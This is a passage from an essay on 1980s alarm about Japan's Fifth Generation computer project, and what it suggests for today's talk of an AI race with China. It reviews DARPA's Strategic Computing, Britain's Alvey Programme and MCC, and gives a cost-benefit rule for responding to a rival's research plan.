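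Prejudice distorted judgment, as money did. Thierer reports that Representative Jack Brooks of Texas said Harry Truman should have dropped four atomic bombs on Japan instead of two, and that a senator called the Japanese "leeches". In 1987 several members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. In a summary on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer wrote that "hysteria" was not too strong a word. Such prejudice makes weak evidence persuasive, even when nobody is campaigning for research funds. Thierer saw a similar danger in 2021, when attacks on Asian Americans were rising.

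McCorduck also discusses China in her memoir. She treats the 2017 plan as a serious bid for leadership and doesn't compare it with the Japanese project. Much of her concern is about surveillance and censorship, for which there is plenty of evidence. But she also repeats an October 2018 news report that Chinese operatives had hidden spy chips in equipment belonging to nearly thirty American companies. She leans towards believing it, although Apple and Amazon called it erroneous and nobody has produced one of the chips in public.

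Daum's trick of swapping the names works because Anderson's claims were so vague. Anderson admitted that he could not prove the conquest and had only scraps of evidence, such as "a whispered word here". A passage like that would fit any successful competitor, so the reader learns very little about either country from it. The trick doesn't work on more specific claims. The finding that a particular Chinese model trails the American frontier by about eight months makes no sense as a statement about Japan in 1985, and nobody could truthfully have written then that Japan was threatening to invade Taiwan. The resemblance is a reason to ignore the vague warnings about China, but it has no bearing on the specific ones.

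Critics can also argue against race framing on grounds that don't depend on whether Japan came to dominate the computer industry. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) draws on China's own history since the late 1970s. He argues that China's approach to AI is explained by its leaders' decision to make science the engine of development and by an authoritarian state's need to keep control of a fast-changing society. In his view, constant talk of a race hides both.

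### Where the comparison breaks down

A claim can be true even if the person making it benefits from being believed. McCorduck attributed Weizenbaum's attacks on AI to disappointment with his own research, but even if she was right, that would not make his forecast less accurate. Other sceptics have motives too. Thierer opposes industrial policy, and he published his essay just after the Senate passed a $250 billion bill of the kind he dislikes. American AI companies now have an obvious reason to stress the Chinese threat, since it supports their requests for government help and for limits on cheaper rivals. These motives affect how far to trust people's word, but they don't change the evidence that others can check.

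The right discount for experts' self-interest is also smaller than it may seem. Suppose that one foreign technology programme in five is a serious threat, and that experts with a stake in the matter warn about nine in ten of the serious ones and eight in ten of the harmless ones. A warning should then raise the estimated chance of a serious threat only from 20 per cent to about 22. That makes it very weak evidence, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate below 20. Likewise, the fact that people with a stake in the matter call China dangerous does not show that it is harmless.

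The wider alarm about Japan was partly right. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies sold most of the world's memory chips, and in 1985 Intel, which had started out in that business, left it. Daum quotes a sober assessment from that year by the head of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, who said that Japan led in the productivity of its car, steel and robot makers while the United States led in fundamental research. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrongly assumed that success in manufacturing would carry over to a new kind of computer. A policymaker who rightly dismissed the warnings about ICOT would still have needed to take those about memory chips seriously.

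The largest difference is military. Japan was an American ally that relied on the United States for its defence, while China is a military rival whose 2017 plan covers defence as well as industry. Even writers who emphasise the Japanese precedent, such as Garvey, accept that this difference matters. Thierer, in a Mercatus Center essay, describes China as "a far more serious threat to U.S. interests than Japan ever was".

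Responsible Statecraft's *Remember when Japan was going to take over the world?* relies more heavily on the parallel. It grants that worries about Tokyo "were less military" but argues that the perceived threat from China is still mainly economic and may fade as Chinese growth slows. Fear of Japan did fade as its growth slowed, but that doesn't show whether the fear was justified. Chinese AI companies have also stayed within months of the American leaders despite China's slower growth.

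Military rivalry makes it more dangerous to underestimate China, but it doesn't make estimates of Chinese capability more accurate. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in favour of the Soviet Union, which was a real enemy, but the United States turned out to be ahead. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely because outsiders cannot check the figures.

### From one alarm to the next

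A single case cannot show how often such warnings are false, especially when critics picked it because the warning failed. The experts of the 1980s also made the opposite mistake of overlooking China, and being less afraid would not have corrected it. Thierer points out that writers who worried about Japan named South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan as possible challengers but hardly considered China. Yet according to Bequelin, in 1984, the year after Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, engineers in Beijing founded China's first private computer company, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a small pattern recognition laboratory that helped lay the foundations of AI.

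The Japanese case is more useful as an example of a warning that went beyond its evidence. ICOT had no machine to test in 1983, so Senator Bingaman had to ask an expert, and that expert was promoting a book and had an interest in funding for his field. Outsiders can now test China's open-weight models themselves, so claims about Chinese capability depend much less on the word of people with a stake in them than claims about Japan did. Claims about what Beijing would do with a lead in AI are harder to test, and a senator still has to rely largely on experts' judgment to assess them.

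## What the counter-programmes of the 1980s achieved

Critics of counter-programmes argue that a government wastes money or does harm when it answers a rival's research plan with one of its own. Four programmes of the 1980s provide a test of this argument, because their backers started or promoted them at least partly as answers to Japan. The programmes missed their most ambitious aims but produced some valuable technology, part of which governments might have paid for anyway.

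### Four answers to Japan

American companies responded early to the Fifth Generation project. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, had been warning company presidents about it. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that partly in response, William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982. The meeting led to the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Members paid for the projects that interested them and had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. They invested about $300 million over eight years. Congress helped in 1984 by cutting by two-thirds the damages that such joint ventures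 could face in antitrust cases.

Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, but a British delegation that went to Tokyo in October 1981 decided it would be better to copy the Japanese approach. This led to the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost £350 million. Companies and universities worked together on chips, software engineering, AI and how people interact with computers. Georghiou (2018), who evaluated Alvey for the government, writes in *To every thing there is a season* that the European Community's ESPRIT programme started shortly after Alvey and used the same model of cooperation, which European research programmes still followed in 2018.

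The American government responded with Strategic Computing. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent $1 billion on it, on top of its normal computing budget. This extra spending was more than twice what the Japanese government spent on the Fifth Generation project.

### How much did Japan matter?

Strategic Computing began with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He believed that budget cuts in the 1970s had left American computer science with too little money for its talent. In autumn 1981, just as Japan was announcing its project, he suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, justified the spending by citing competition with Japan.

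Cooper didn't think the Fifth Generation project was a major threat. He and Kahn went to Japan and concluded that the Japanese were well behind and on the wrong track. By May 1983 a new draft named the Soviet Union as the rival instead, while the three main areas of research stayed the same. But Congress, which had heard testimony from Feigenbaum, was worried about Japan. A senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the danger, and recommended giving the agency more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. Cooper later admitted that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies" and that he had gone to Japan to collect material for the purpose.

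Kahn would probably have asked for the money for Strategic Computing without Japan, and President Reagan's defence build-up offered another way to get it. The Japanese project made his request much more persuasive, and may have made the programme larger or earlier. Roland and Shiman treat Japan as one of four causes, along with Kahn's belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's defence spending, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. Alarm about Japan probably mattered more in Britain, where Margaret Thatcher's government disliked helping industry and Georghiou finds it remarkable that so large a programme won support.

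### A pyramid of technologies

Kahn drew his plan as a pyramid. At the bottom were shared services for researchers, such as computer networks and chip fabrication. Above them came better chips, then computers with many processors working in parallel, then AI software, and at the top "machine intelligence". The chips would make the parallel computers possible, and those computers would run AI programs fast enough for military use.

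Kahn expected uses to emerge as the technology improved. Cooper wanted to start from specific military products, because he thought Congress would not pay for anything vaguer. The plan published in October 1983 therefore promised a product for each service: a self-driving scout vehicle for the army, a computerised assistant for air force pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the fuel is low and the nearest base is closed, look for another base". Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The planners thought the scout vehicle would need 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second. They also wanted a general expert system that users could adapt to almost any task by supplying new rules, so that programmers wouldn't have to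 start again for each customer.

The results differed widely from one part of the programme to another:

| Part of the programme | Aim in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scout vehicle | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h and report on a target | Ended early; related research vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Pilot's assistant | Help with everything from navigation to tactics | Some useful components; ended early |
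| Naval battle planning | Infer what the enemy is doing and simulate possible responses | Two working expert systems for the navy |
| General expert system | One system that could serve many uses | Failure; programmers wrote separate software for each task |
| Speech recognition | 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy cockpit | Goals met or exceeded |
| Parallel computers | A 1,000-processor system by 1987 | Commercial machines, but hard to program for most purposes |

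The general expert system failed even though the faster computers arrived. Rules that worked on a small problem interacted in too many ways on a large one, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything a human expert knows. Gwern Branwen adds in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, that expert systems handled raw images and sound badly. Vision software built for one setting was also of little use in another. Salisbury (2020) explains in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that a system that could guide a vehicle could not be turned into one for a factory.

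The scout vehicle also worked only in a narrow range of conditions. Its vision system misread shadows, patches of new asphalt and dirt on the road. When engineers added a device to turn the camera on bends, the vehicle began to veer from side to side until it left the road. Branwen calls the vehicles of the time useless, but traces Waymo's robotaxis back to them through DARPA's later driverless-car races. If that is right, the work led to useful vehicles decades after the planned date and after several more rounds of spending.

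### What lasted

Parallel computing was probably the programme's main technical success. DARPA supported Thinking Machines, a new company whose Connection Machine used thousands of simple processors, and competing designs from Intel and others. Branwen considers this investment a big success because it proved that such computers could be many times faster than conventional ones, and that companies could build, program and sell them. Roland and Shiman are more reserved because the machines remained very hard to program for most tasks. In 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for neglecting software and buying no major new machines from competitors of Intel and Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

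Researchers also benefited from MOSIS, a service that made computer chips to their designs and combined many designs in one production run to share the cost. A student could email a design and receive a working chip within two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year. Researchers used it to make early graphics chips and several new kinds of processor. But DARPA had started MOSIS in 1979, before Japan announced its project, so alarm about that project can explain at most some of the service's later support.

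Speech recognition moved into military and commercial products. Salisbury attributes the progress in speech recognition and language software to faster computers and help from linguists. Deep learning has since replaced the statistical methods of that period.

The boldest claim for Strategic Computing concerns DART, a logistics planning program that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report, without endorsing it, the view that DART's contribution to the war justified everything the programme had spent on AI. Branwen cites a stronger version from a 2002 article, which attributes to Victor Reis, DARPA's director during the war, the claim that DART repaid thirty years of the agency's AI spending within a few months. Branwen points out that this could equally mean that wars are very expensive, that military planning had been very inefficient, or that DARPA had never spent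 much on AI. Reis was also judging his own agency's work. DART was a late addition to the programme, and nobody in 1983 could have counted on a large war in which to use it.

Alvey had similar results. Georghiou and his fellow evaluators found that it had largely met its technical aims and had built up a large community of researchers. One of its projects, on mobile information systems, was an important step towards the cellular network that became Vodafone. But leading British participants such as GEC and Plessey continued to decline, and few firms were willing or able to turn the research into products. One project stalled because its contract required British hardware, which someone compared to a Trabant and the American alternative to a Ferrari. Georghiou argues that the programme did not do more for the industry because the government paid only for early-stage research and did little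 about training, customers or long-term investment.

### Over-promising or bad timing?

Salisbury concludes that the Pentagon should not promise too much. She grants that ambitious projects often produce smaller successes, but thinks these look poor beside the programme's $1 billion cost and missed goals. She quotes critics who in 1984 described the plan as a mixture of "ordinary naivete" and "unwarranted optimism". Disappointment with both Alvey and Strategic Computing contributed to the "AI winter", the loss of interest and funding that hit the field at the end of the decade.

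Branwen thinks the technology was not ready. Today's AI systems learn from data and improve with more data and computing power, but the computers of the 1980s were thousands of times too slow for that. On this view, an agency like DARPA can speed up a maturing technology or fill a gap that companies have left, but it cannot make an immature technology work. Roland and Shiman put more weight on people, describing frequent changes of leadership and at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. But they too conclude that the state of the technology determined where the programme ended up.

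The two explanations are compatible. More modest promises would not have produced a general expert system, but they might have limited the spending on one. In December 1984 Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, warned in an appendix to a Pentagon advisory report that the programme might waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended powerful small computers, which the market was already improving.

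Salisbury notes, however, that Congress had made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. An honest proposal might have received nothing. Counter-programmes are especially prone to this problem because they start when a rival makes an announcement, whether or not the technology is ready, and because frightened funders reward whoever promises most.

### Competition or state support

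Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the 2020 forecast that China would not overtake the United States, draws a different lesson from the same period. Frey (2025) argues in *How America outcompeted Japan* that the United States pulled ahead of Japan in the 1990s because of open competition and because its companies could rearrange their supply chains worldwide as technology changed, not because of tariffs or support for national champions, companies that a government selects for help. He accuses the second Trump administration of forgetting this. His examples include its demand for 15 per cent of the revenue from certain chip sales to China and the "golden share" it took in U.S. Steel.

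The history of Strategic Computing gives Frey some support. DARPA's favoured supplier of parallel computers went bankrupt, and the big gains in computing came from cheap processors that companies sold to ordinary customers. But besides funding Strategic Computing, the American government relaxed antitrust law for research consortia and shared the cost of Sematech, a group of chipmakers that aimed to slow Japan's advance in memory chips. Since competition and state support operated at the same time, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed to the American recovery. Frey's case is also stronger against tariffs and national champions than against public research, which can help many competing firms at once, as MOSIS did.

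The best defence of the alarm is that it led to funding for research of this kind. Strategic Computing brought new money into computer science without taking it from existing computer science projects, and it trained people and equipped laboratories. Roland and Shiman think it probably spent its funds as effectively as any government research programme. Still, the money could have been used for other things, and a government that wanted faster computers and better speech recognition could have paid for them without inventing an enemy, though Congress might not have agreed.

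### When a false alarm is worth answering

A response can be sensible even if the threat turns out to be imaginary, just as fire insurance is sensible for a house that never burns. As a rough rule, a government should respond if

chance that the threat is real × loss the response would avert > cost of the response.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival's programme is a real threat, and that a $1 billion response would avert a $20 billion loss if it is. The expected benefit is 10 per cent of $20 billion, or $2 billion, which is twice the cost. The response is worth making even though the alarm is probably false, and would be worth making at any probability above 5 per cent.

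The loss averted is the easiest figure to exaggerate. It includes only the damage that the response would prevent, which may be far less than the damage the rival could do. If the $1 billion programme would avert only $5 billion in losses, the expected benefit falls to $500 million, which is less than the programme costs. A response built on technology that doesn't work averts nothing. Useful by-products reduce the net cost. If the programme also yields research worth $400 million, its net cost is $600 million, and on the original figures a 3 per cent chance of a real threat is enough to break even.

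Racing can also create dangers, for example if developers cut corners on safety to stay ahead. If the response adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $200 billion, the expected cost rises by $2 billion, which is more than the whole research budget. The total is then $3 billion, so a response with an expected benefit of $2 billion is no longer worthwhile. The chance of a real threat would have to exceed 15 per cent to justify it.

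Some experts think that describing AI as a race adds to the danger. A collection of essays from Cambridge, announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), disputes the idea that AI is a contest only one of two superpowers can win. The contributors warn that this idea can become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices politicians consider, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

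The 1980s provide little evidence on how large such dangers are. In an arms race, each side spends more because the other does. But in what Garvey calls the first AI arms race, Japan's government spent only about half of what it had announced in 1981, even though its rivals had all started programmes of their own. Japan was also an American ally, and its project had no military role. Some American computer scientists feared that Strategic Computing would lead to weapons that chose their own targets, or to computers in control of nuclear missiles, but the programme never came close to building a machine that could do either.
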